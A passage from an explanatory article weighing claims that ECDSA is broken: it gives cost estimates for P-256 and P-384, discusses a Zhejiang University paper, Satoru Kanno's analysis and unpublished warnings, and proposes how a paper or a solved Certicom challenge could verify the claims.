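The O hides an unknown constant. If it were 1, with logarithms to base 2, the formula would give 2^152 steps for P-256, more than Pollard's rho needs, and the new method would be faster only for keys longer than 65,536 bits. A constant of 0.46 would bring P-256 down to 2^70 and P-384 to 2^103, but nobody has shown that the method can come close to this.

On 24 November a team at Zhejiang University posted a version that uses no random choices, and social media users announced that ECDSA was broken. In *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, the Japanese engineer Satoru Kanno (菅野) worked through the procedure for P-256 and found that one step alone, an exhaustive search through combinations, would take far more computation than Pollard's rho. He saw no reason to change the estimate of 128-bit security, though neither he nor the Zhejiang paper had examined whether a different way of counting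 the combinations would be faster.

Root.cz suggests that these papers may explain why the NSA keeps only the larger curves. They are a plausible starting point for a private improvement, since the AI companies supplied the key ingredient themselves. But any attack whose running time grows almost exponentially with curve size would leave P-384 much safer than P-256, so the NSA's choice of curves is not evidence for this method in particular.

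### Evidence without a paper

The warnings are testimony from people who have seen something that others cannot check. This is weaker evidence than the zero-knowledge proof that Google published for its secret quantum circuit, since no comparable proof exists for the December discoveries. The testimony should still be taken seriously, because the agencies and companies have something to lose if they are wrong. Google, for example, will annoy many website owners if the danger turns out to be minor.

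The discoveries may not stay secret for long. Schneier expects OpenAI's restriction on its researchers to help for only a few months, until openly available models catch up. The defensive advice also gives other researchers a strong clue about where to look, much as Google's announcement of a better circuit encouraged others to reconstruct it.

A paper would settle the matter if it gave the number of steps for P-256, the memory and any other inputs the attack needs, and the reason P-384 is safer. Others could then run the method on curves of 80, 96 and 112 bits and check whether the work grows as predicted. If the paper described a known method with faster code, the inference about new mathematics would be wrong.

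The discoverers could also prove that they have a better attack, without revealing it, by solving one of Certicom's public challenges. Solving the 131-bit challenge would prove little, because Pollard's rho can already do that with enough GPUs. Solving the 163-bit challenge with Pollard's rho would take about 3 × 10^24 steps, or 35 billion GPU-days. If breaking P-256 now takes 2^100 steps, the same proportional reduction in the exponent would bring the 163-bit challenge down to about 2^64 steps, which a large AI company could run.
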